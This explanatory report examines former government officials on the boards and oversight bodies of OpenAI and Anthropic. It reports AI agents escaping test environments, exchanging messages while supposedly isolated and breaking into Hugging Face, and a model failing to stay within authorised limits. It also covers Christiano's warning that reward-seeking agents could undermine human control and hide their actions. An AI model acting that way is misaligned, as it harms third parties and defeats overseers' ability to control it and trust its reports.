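Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired staff to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in a lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, so this does not prove that he thinks little of the SSC. But without their own analysts, the committee's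 members have few ways to check the company's briefings.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, or could have no practical effect. Calvin is one of the people behind Not For Private Gain, whose later criticism is largely about the second possibility.

The agreements also allow state law enforcement officials to ask OpenAI whether its safety committee is working, and require senior company staff to be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter. A committee member who objects to a release therefore has some indirect government support, whether or not they have worked for a government.

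### Paul Nakasone and the month he joined

Nakasone ran the NSA and US Cyber Command from 2018 until February 2024. OpenAI announced his appointment on 13 June 2024 and gave security as the main reason. It said he would help it protect its systems against increasingly capable attackers and understand how AI could detect cyberattacks on institutions such as hospitals and banks. Taylor praised his cybersecurity experience. These reasons concern security more than safety, though the incidents of 2026 would link the two more closely.

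Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who disclosed the agency's mass surveillance programmes in 2013, called Nakasone's appointment a "willful, calculated betrayal" of people's rights and told the public never to trust OpenAI. He feared that the company would share users' data with the state. His objection was about surveillance and doesn't show how Nakasone would vote on a dangerous model. But an employee who shares Snowden's distrust may not want to take a safety concern to a committee that includes Nakasone. No public survey or testimony shows whether OpenAI's staff feel this way.

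Nine days before the appointment, 13 current and former employees of AI companies had published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. They asked companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body
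- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from retaliating against people who go public after other routes have failed.

OpenAI replied that employees could already use an anonymous hotline and the SSC, which still included Altman at the time. Nakasone's arrival added a member who did not depend on Altman for his career, but it did not create the protected route to regulators that the signatories wanted. The letter was about confidentiality and retaliation, which a new director can influence but not fix alone.

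Little is publicly known about what Nakasone has done since. He was on the SSC when its first review ended with Altman leaving the committee and the committee gaining the power to delay releases. His arguments in that review and any votes he has cast are not public. He is not known to have publicly criticized an OpenAI release, but this is weak evidence of agreement, since a director's duty of confidentiality would discourage him from doing so.

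Nakasone still appears to serve. O'Brien listed him as one of the SSC's four members in November 2025, and OpenAI's June 2026 list of directors includes him. After Christiano's appointment in September 2026, a reader counted nine people on both boards. The June list gives the same number if one keeps Nakasone, adds the two bank executives who joined in July and leaves out Kolter. No later source reports that he has left.

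His one-year ban on contacting his former department and his two-year ban on lobbying the Defense Department had both expired by about early 2026. He is now much freer to help OpenAI in Washington, except on particular matters he handled in office. He therefore became more useful to the company as a contact while he was judging its models, a combination that resource dependence theory gives reason to watch.

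A military contract would be the clearest test of whether Nakasone's background affects his judgment. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the SSC reviewed its contract with the Pentagon. If it did, Nakasone would have been judging work for the department where he spent his career. He would have known better than his colleagues how soldiers might misuse or over-trust a model, but also had more reason to want the department to have it. Without an answer from OpenAI, outsiders cannot observe either effect.

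### Paul Christiano's warning

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He then joined the government, where he has evaluated advanced models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor.

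In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and warned that the figures express his beliefs rather than the output of a precise model. He argued that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people, which could speed up progress sharply within months. He also argued that developers train their agents to get as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents make this more than a theoretical worry.

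Before attending his first meeting, he said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. He also listed slowing development among the steps a company can take alone.

The OpenAI Foundation's announcement called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said that governance is stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company, but he is only an observer on the company's board. He and Kolter are the two Foundation directors without a vote there, which is the number the Delaware commitment requires. Both sit on the SSC. If its other members have not changed, the committee now has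 five people, including two government-affiliated directors.

His warning should not count as evidence that government service makes directors outspoken. Christiano had worked on the danger of losing control of AI for years before he joined a federal agency, and OpenAI could have appointed him for that work alone. Some of his peers think government made him quieter. One commenter on a copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use, recalled that Christiano had largely stopped posting when he joined the government and suggested that he had traded his public voice for influence. Others found the new statement stark by his earlier standards, even if his role as a director had softened its tone. These are only impressions from people who follow his work.

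In the same discussion, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which included a ban on disparaging the company, when he left in 2021, and that he had not discussed it publicly before. One reader took this as evidence that he might not blow the whistle when it mattered, while another found his explanation reasonable. A different critic argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with less integrity. Both criticisms concern his ties to the company, and a director who is independent of Altman can still hesitate to damage an institution he helped to build.

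### What recusal costs each side

Christiano's two roles overlap because CAISI tests the kind of model that OpenAI sells. Section 208, the federal conflict-of-interest law, bars him from taking part in any "particular matter" at the agency that would directly and predictably affect the Foundation's finances. A broad policy for the whole economy usually isn't a particular matter, but testing one company's model can be, and so can a rule aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies, such as the developers of the most advanced models.

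Christiano told readers on LessWrong that he owns no OpenAI equity, but the law still attributes the Foundation's financial interests to him because he is one of its directors. Not For Private Gain values the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion. An agency can grant a written waiver if it decides that an interest is too small to affect an employee's work, which would be hard to argue here. The Foundation's announcement says that he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal probably covers other companies' models because a poor result for a rival could help OpenAI.

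**Example: one report, two roles**

Suppose CAISI tests an OpenAI model before release and finds that it can break into well-defended networks. As a government adviser, Christiano cannot help design the test, interpret the result or decide what the agency should recommend. If CAISI sends its findings to OpenAI and the company passes them to the SSC, he can read them as a director and argue for a delay, but he cannot ask a colleague at CAISI for a tougher test.

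Christiano's recusal deprives the government of a good deal of expertise. He is one of the best-known specialists in evaluating advanced models, and the Foundation's announcement lists evaluation among his main work at CAISI. He can presumably still help with research methods and general standards, provided that work doesn't turn into decisions about particular companies. Even when he is recused from a decision, his colleagues may find it awkward to criticize a company whose board includes someone they work with.

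OpenAI keeps Christiano's vote but loses part of what companies usually want from a director with government ties. Sections 203 and 205 of Title 18 generally bar federal employees from representing a private organisation before federal agencies, with looser limits for some part-time advisers. The Foundation has not said which kind of employee he is. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal companies' confidential information without legal authority. If Christiano learned at CAISI that a rival had solved a safety problem OpenAI regards as insoluble, he could not tell the SSC how.

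Christiano's dual role weakens safety dissent mainly because he is badly placed to make the implied threat that an agency may soon hear about a problem. He has to keep OpenAI's confidences as a director and stay out of OpenAI's affairs at CAISI. He could still testify under oath if a court or Congress required it. He could also resign from either post, though leaving CAISI would not free him to disclose what he learned there.

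There is no public record that he will withdraw from any of the SSC's decisions. He might do so when the committee discusses OpenAI's dealings with CAISI. If he did and the other four members were present, a tied vote would again be possible. The conflict would become harder to manage if the US government accepted OpenAI's proposal that it take a stake in AI companies, because his employer would then gain financially from the company he oversees.

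### The committee during the incidents and pauses of 2026

Since 2024, OpenAI has made several decisions that the SSC could have objected to. No individual member's vote or view on any of them is public.

| Decision or event | Government-affiliated members | What is public about the SSC's part |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal requests to delay models, before mid-May 2026 | Nakasone | Kolter testified that the committee made them |
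| Escapes from test environments and the attack on Hugging Face, May to July 2026 | Nakasone | Its role beforehand is unknown; OpenAI said it would oversee the investigation |
| Two-week pause in some training, announced on 18 August | Nakasone | No committee order or vote is public |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Nakasone | It had authority to block the release; no vote or reasoning is public |
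| Further pause and delay of the next model, late September | Nakasone and Christiano | No committee order or vote is public |

The delay requests are the best evidence that the committee's objections can affect a release. In 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, citing confidentiality. In May 2026, under oath in Musk's lawsuit, he testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee's questions or requests for data had held up a model on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which reported the testimony, notes that the dates and reasons remain unknown.

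Nakasone was on the SSC when it gained the power to delay releases, and public lists give no sign that he has left it since. His presence therefore did not prevent either request, but he may have proposed them, gone along with them, or opposed them and lost. The absence of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that management could easily accept.

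The Hugging Face incident shows what can happen before a problem reaches directors. In May 2026 an OpenAI team noticed that supposedly isolated AI agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. Hundreds of agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own systems were responsible.

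This was a failure in Nakasone's own field. As a former head of Cyber Command, he understands how to isolate a network, limit credentials and watch for intruders far better than most directors. His expertise could have helped in June only if the committee had heard about the warning signs, and OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the SSC. If someone did, the case would count against the idea that a security expert on the board leads to quicker action. If nobody did, it would reflect more on OpenAI's internal reporting than on Nakasone.

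OpenAI slowed model development in August, citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety rules (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Staff would also have to pause suspicious activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

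That last rule may do more for safety dissent than another board seat, because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure, and an engineer no longer has to win an argument first. Mia Glaese, who oversees evaluations at OpenAI, explained the slowdown to Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development*, and said she supported finding a way to pause more broadly when necessary. She spoke for the company, and it is unclear from her account whether the SSC demanded the slowdown or heard about it afterwards. The committee may not have had the power to order it. The agreements with the attorneys general expressly mention halting a release, but a pause in training would have to count as one of the other safeguards the committee may require.

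OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model's release two days later, described stronger protections against harmful use. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, the SSC has the final say on releases. The committee must therefore have approved Astra or chosen not to stop it. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of its approach to safety.

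The committee had few standards for judging Astra. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's risk thresholds, did not yet specify safeguards for a model at the Critical level. Members had to rely more on their own judgement, which probably gave Nakasone's opinion extra weight on a question about cyberattacks. His background is not enough to tell what that opinion was, because a former cyber commander might see such a model mainly as a weapon that others could misuse, or as a tool that defenders need before their adversaries build one.

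Christiano joined six days after Astra's release. By the end of the month OpenAI had paused more training and delayed its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Toner called the delay "a good decision" in an interview for WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She also said competition made it hard to trust any developer to weigh the risks as the public would want.

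No public document describes Christiano's role in the decision to wait. He had listed slower development among the available remedies less than three weeks earlier, but the timing is weak evidence that he influenced the decision. OpenAI had already paused training in August without him, and the test results gave management a reason to wait whoever sat on the committee. He may have strengthened the case for waiting or made executives expect a harder review.

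OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require a public report on its mission at least once a year, which made the first due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose in that report when the SSC required safeguards or delays, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack, and what staff it has. The dates of the safeguards and delays would be enough to show whether the committee acted before management did.

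## Anthropic: former officials in its governance during a dispute with the government

Directors with government ties sit on an OpenAI committee that can object to what the company does, but the best-documented objection at Anthropic in 2026 was the company's objection to what the government wanted to do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, refused to let the US military use the company's Claude models for two purposes, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A former White House official had joined the board two weeks earlier, and a former foreign-policy official already sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects most of the directors.

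### How the trust elects directors

The trust's special stock, Class T, earns no profit but lets the trustees elect and remove directors. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in 2023, it said the trustees would choose more directors as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. The company's board picked the first five trustees. Since then, trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms.

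NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that trustees cannot dismiss Amodei directly because their power works only through board seats. If a director objected to a release and lost the vote, trustees who agreed with the objection could keep that director and replace some of the others. The new majority could then delay the model or dismiss the chief executive. This might take weeks, so it is a better defence against a long pattern of recklessness than against one hasty launch.

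loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the LessWrong forum, set out who had elected whom as of 7 October. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was empty. Jay Kreps, who was on Anthropic's list earlier in the year, was no longer a director.

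The trust needed all four of its seats filled to have a majority on the board, because its directors could then outvote the others four to three. With one seat empty, they could only tie three to three, and the company's charter at the time let Amodei, as chief executive, break ties. Nobody has reported a vote that split this way.

Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq on 19 November left the trust with four of the seven board seats, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders now hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining three directors, so ordinary investors cannot outvote the founders or the trust.

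Critics have long doubted that the trust could defy the company's owners. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued, before the listing, that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. Anthropic itself had described the trust as an experiment and disclosed that large enough majorities of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, with the required majority rising as the trust gained power. loops found no such override in the charter, where even converting the Class T share needs the trust's consent, and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

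The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new share structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, insiders are now the people most able to undo the trust's decisions. That could help a trustee who defends a safety objection that staff share, but it would leave a trustee vulnerable to being overruled when defending an unpopular one.

### Liddell and the trustees

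| Person | Position at Anthropic | Government background |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Liddell | Director since February 2026; member of the safety and risk committee | Deputy White House chief of staff in President Trump's first term; director of the American Technology Council |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee since June 2025 | Worked at the State Department and the National Security Council, and advised Senator John McCain |
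| Ben Bernanke | Trustee since July 2026 | Chair of the Federal Reserve, 2006 to 2014 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee since October 2026 | Member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology |

Government is a small part of Liddell's career. When Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment on 13 February, it listed his jobs as chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper ahead of his White House post. Daniela Amodei praised his record at "the intersection of technology, public service, and governance". He left the White House in January 2021, so the only remaining restriction on his arguing Anthropic's case to the administration is the permanent ban on specific matters he handled there.

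Liddell also sits on the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee, whose only other member is Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis (Reuters, in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026)). Neither man has a background in AI research, whereas OpenAI's equivalent committee includes two specialists. Narasimhan is used to deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell, and Liddell is used to examining information that a finance department would rather not disclose. They would still depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to explain a test result. Reuters does not mention the committee having any power to hold back a model.

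The committee resembles the one that the White House Accord calls for at each signatory, so a former Trump aide may end up certifying Anthropic's controls under an agreement with Trump.

Three of the four current members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have government ties. The fourth, chair Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but the trust lost its best-known AI safety specialist when Paul Christiano left in 2024 to work for the government. None of the current four became known for work on AI safety. thezvi concludes that the LTBT "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

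That judgement may be too harsh on people whose job is to choose directors. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates without taking orders from the president. That experience is useful to a trustee whose company is in dispute with a president, but it would not help him tell whether a model is concealing its aims. Stubbs shared in the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which few physicists expected. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), Daniela Amodei said he had followed evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field".

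Stubbs is the trustee whose two roles are closest to conflict. He advises the government on defence technology and helps choose the board of a company that the Pentagon calls a security risk. JASON's members generally work under contract, so the conflict-of-interest law that forces Christiano to recuse himself at his federal agency probably does not bind Stubbs in the same way. Kahn does not mention any arrangement to keep Stubbs's roles apart.

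### Matheny's exit and Cuéllar's new job

Jason Matheny was one of the first five trustees. He ran the RAND Corporation and had earlier worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House. He left the trust in December 2023. Anthropic later said he had wanted to prevent any conflict with RAND's policy work.

RAND advises the US government on AI, among other subjects. Readers of its advice could reasonably ask whether its president, Matheny, wanted rules that suited Anthropic, even though he had no money in the company. Matheny addressed this concern by giving up his role as an Anthropic trustee. This protected RAND's reputation, but Anthropic lost a trustee who understood the government and had thought about catastrophic risk for years.

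Fontaine has a similar pair of roles. His think tank, the Center for a New American Security, publishes on defence and AI, and he has remained an Anthropic trustee. The cases differ because RAND depends far more on federal research contracts, but Fontaine has still accepted the conflict that Matheny thought worth avoiding. Readers now have an obvious reason to ask whether his role at Anthropic influences his centre's recommendations on military AI.

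Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, had helped to lead the state's working group on advanced AI models. When he joined the trust, Shah said in Anthropic's announcement that the trust needed leaders who understood geopolitical competition over AI. Kahn reports that Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

Cuéllar had been one of the trustees who could remove a majority of Anthropic's board, and he now works for managers whom that board supervises. His move raises a harder question than Matheny's. The trust's authority comes from its members having no financial interest in Anthropic, and executives normally have one. A trustee who hopes for an executive post has a reason to avoid offending the people who could offer it, long before any offer. There is no evidence that Cuéllar held back an objection for this reason, and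 he may not have considered the job until shortly before he took it.

A one-year waiting period before trustees could work for Anthropic, like the rule for some federal procurement officials, would reduce the problem. A more distant job prospect would matter less to trustees while they served. However, some good candidates would decline to become trustees because of the wait.

### The refusal and the designation

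MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* says the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. Negotiations failed, and on 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, which allows the department to keep a supplier's products out of its systems and its contractors' work.

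| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 February | Liddell joins Anthropic's board |
| 24 February | A revised Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect |
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the designation |
| 3 March | Hegseth issues the formal determination, under two laws |
| Late June | The Commerce Department lifts export restrictions on two Anthropic models |
| August | A federal judge in California finds the designation unlawful under one of the laws |
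| 25 September | The appeals court in Washington upholds it under the other, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The administration opposes a rehearing |

The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for the department, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Other agencies may still buy Anthropic's products.

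The export restrictions came from a different department and were temporary. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that relies on Politico, says that the Commerce Department lifted them in late June after months of confrontation between the company and the administration. They appear to have applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) links with export restrictions. Newsbeast does not connect the decision to lift them with Liddell or any trustee. It also does not show that the restrictions were a punishment, because both models had unusual cyber capabilities that could have worried export officials regardless of the dispute.

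### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin considered a defence procurement law that she read as applying to suppliers with hostile motives. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her August finding that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing them. In her view, the officials had no clear reason to believe that the company would sabotage its model.

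The appeals court in Washington considered the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The question was therefore whether the department could reasonably regard Claude as unreliable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges found it sufficient that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

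This is also a serious safety argument. Soldiers who plan around a tool need to know that it will work, and Anthropic does build restrictions into Claude. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) defends the ruling on these grounds and says that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose limits could interfere with essential operations. The administration's demand also rests on the view that Congress and the courts should decide which uses of force are allowed, and that a contractor that forbids a use they permit is putting its own judgement above theirs. Hegseth said the ruling confirmed that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk.

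Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". A buyer who knows the limits in advance can choose another product, whereas an exclusion order also penalises the contractor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic as later arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

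Seventeen former senior national-security officials supported that second complaint on 20 October. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. In their filing, they point out that Hegseth announced his decision four days before he issued the formal determination, and argue that the reasons came afterwards. Foretek (2026) adds in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, also urged a rehearing.

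By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration told the judges on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal question.

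### What a connected director could do

Most safety dissent starts with one person who thinks their employer is taking too much risk. In this dispute, the objector, Amodei, led Anthropic and sat on its board, and his opponent was the government, a customer that could punish the company. A director with government ties could have made his refusal easier or harder to sustain.

Liddell could have helped by explaining how the White House makes such decisions, which officials had doubts, and whether the administration was likely to carry out a threat. He could also have spoken for the company. An administration may find it harder to keep treating a developer as a political opponent when the person speaking for it worked for the same president. His support for refusing would also have reassured directors who worried that it was naive.

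A director could also have used the same knowledge to argue against the refusal. He might have said, with some authority, that the department would never use the model as Amodei feared, or that no company survives a fight with the Pentagon. Colleagues without his experience would have found either claim hard to check. He might also have wanted to return to government, and not wanted a public quarrel with it on his record.

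**Example: two ways to rewrite a clause**

Officials might insist on "all lawful uses" because they fear that a model will stop working during an operation. A director who understands this fear could suggest that Anthropic list the tasks Claude will perform and promise long notice before changing the list. This would preserve both of the company's limits and remove the officials' best argument against them. Another director might suggest accepting "all lawful uses" and adding a promise that the department will follow its own rules on surveillance. The department would then decide when the surveillance limit applied, even though the proposal looks like a compromise.

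Both directors in the example are useful negotiators, but they differ in whether they want to keep the limits. A list of their past government jobs does not show this difference.

Reports of the dispute identify Amodei as the person who refused and do not describe anything Liddell or Fontaine did, so they support only modest conclusions. The two directors' presence did not prevent the designation or make Anthropic give in. Liddell had been a director for only two weeks when Hegseth made his announcement, so he had little time to influence either outcome. He may have made the outcome less severe, argued for accepting the Pentagon's terms and lost, or left the matter to others.

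The ties may have given so little protection partly because they were to particular people. Liddell served in Trump's first administration, Fontaine worked for McCain, one of Trump's main Republican critics, and Cuéllar, then a trustee, had served under Democratic presidents. Studies of political connections often count any past office as a connection, but in a dispute with current officials, past office under someone else may not help the company, or may hurt it.

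Among people with government experience, the clearest support for the refusal came from the seventeen former officials outside Anthropic's governance, who signed a public argument that a court could weigh. A director who signed the same filing would have seemed to be defending the company's interests. The signatories were not neutral either, since Haines, Sullivan and Rice all served Democratic presidents, although the group had worked in administrations of both parties, according to MeriTalk.

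Those officials also warned that other developers will have less reason to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the government has raised c, the cost of objecting, for every director of a company that sells to it. Directors who can lower c are now more valuable, so developers have a stronger motive to appoint former officials. Whether these appointees protect the safeguards or negotiate them away will depend on what the board wants from them.

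### The pledge to pause

Three days before the designation, Anthropic loosened one of its safety commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

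Anthropic's explanation was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would continue and set the pace. Critics answer that a commitment that lapses when competition is close won't apply when it is most needed. The company's position has not changed much since. According to thezvi's reading of the October prospectus, Anthropic will on its own initiative let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

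Liddell joined the board eleven days before the new policy took effect. The timing and his background give some fair reasons to suspect a connection. He came from an administration that favours rapid development, and a former finance chief might be expected to dislike a promise to stop work. But several other facts could explain the timing equally well.

Completely rewriting a technical policy probably takes months, so most of the work must have been done before Liddell joined the board. The board had six members that February, according to Anthropic's announcement of his appointment, so his vote could have changed the result only if the other five were almost evenly divided. Nobody has reported such a division. Anthropic also faced pressure from competitors, regardless of who sat on its board. The people who chose Liddell could even have favoured a less restrictive policy already and chosen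 him because they wanted a director who agreed.

Such coincidences are also common at a company that often changes its policies and directors. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the same policy's security requirements, and two weeks later it appointed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix with no government career. That timing does not show that former technology executives weaken security rules.

The dispute with the Pentagon is further evidence against the simple story that Liddell's arrival made Anthropic more willing to please the administration. Such an effect would most likely have shown in this dispute, but Anthropic refused to give up two limits on what the military could do. In the same week, it dropped a promise that limited its own development. Someone who suspects Liddell's influence could reply that the founders cared more about the military limits and would have overruled him, which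 is possible but would also mean that he was not the one deciding.

The previous version of the policy required the board to approve changes in consultation with the trust, so both bodies should have seen the revision. Without minutes or any public record of the trustees' advice, outsiders do not know whether the board approved the new text before or after Liddell joined, whether he took part, or whether any trustee objected. A record of the approval would be better evidence than the dates, and dated drafts would be almost as useful. If a January draft already lacked the pledge, his appointment could not have caused its removal.

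### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and an amended version on 2 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the company's governance structure "novel" and describes the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The phrase accurately describes the trustees' financial interests, but it does not address Fontaine's or Stubbs's other commitments, or the possibility that a trustee will later become an executive.

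Reuters explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements on independent directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee. Such committees normally propose board candidates, so Amodei, an executive, has a say in who supervises executives, at least for the seats the trust does not fill. Hastings, whom the trust elected, is the lead independent director.

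Newsbeast, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic warns the government could investigate it, enforce rules selectively, treat it poorly in procurement and make visa decisions that affect its employees. Anthropic also says its executives' public positions on AI safety and regulation have already drawn criticism from influential politicians and regulators. The warning does not name Trump. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation among the risks investors face.

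Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so a long list is weak evidence of what its leaders expect. But under US securities law, directors can be liable to investors for serious misstatements in a prospectus. Liddell, a former aide to Trump, therefore shares legal responsibility for a public statement that the government might treat Anthropic unfairly because of its views on safety. This does not show that he agreed with the refusal that led to the dispute.

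Critics of the prospectus worry more about the founders than about the government. The L.A. Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders must trust seven people to do the right thing for humanity and will have no voice if they do not. thezvi thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic in effect replies that insulation from investors lets it give up profit. It tells investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

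A board that investors cannot remove is freer to refuse a military contract. But that also leaves an employee or director who thinks the founders are taking too much risk with fewer allies, mainly the trustees. The money at stake also makes any refusal harder. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease computing power and other resources at about $895 billion, of which nearly $70 billion falls due within a year. The company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

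Now that Anthropic is listed, the disclosure rule for directors who resign in protest applies to Liddell and the other directors, but not to trustees who resign for the same reason.

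## Seats and shares held by the state: ByteDance, US defence contractors and proposed stakes in AI labs

Anthropic's former officials had worked for particular politicians, and those ties gave the company little visible protection in a dispute with different politicians. A formal link to the state, through a share, a charter or a contract, instead gives the government a say in who sits on the board, and that say can pass from one administration to the next. A state appointee may have instructions, whereas former officials can mostly decide for themselves how much of their old employer's view to bring to a meeting. Other directors also have to assume that what they say in front of a state appointee could reach the government.

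| Director | Who chooses the director | Who can remove the director | What the director owes the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former official, such as Nakasone at OpenAI | Whoever elects the board | The same people | Secrecy about classified work, and limits on lobbying |
| State appointee at ByteDance's Beijing unit | A state-owned shareholder | Presumably the same shareholder | Not public |
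| Government director at US Steel | The US president | The president | The ordinary duties of a serving federal employee |
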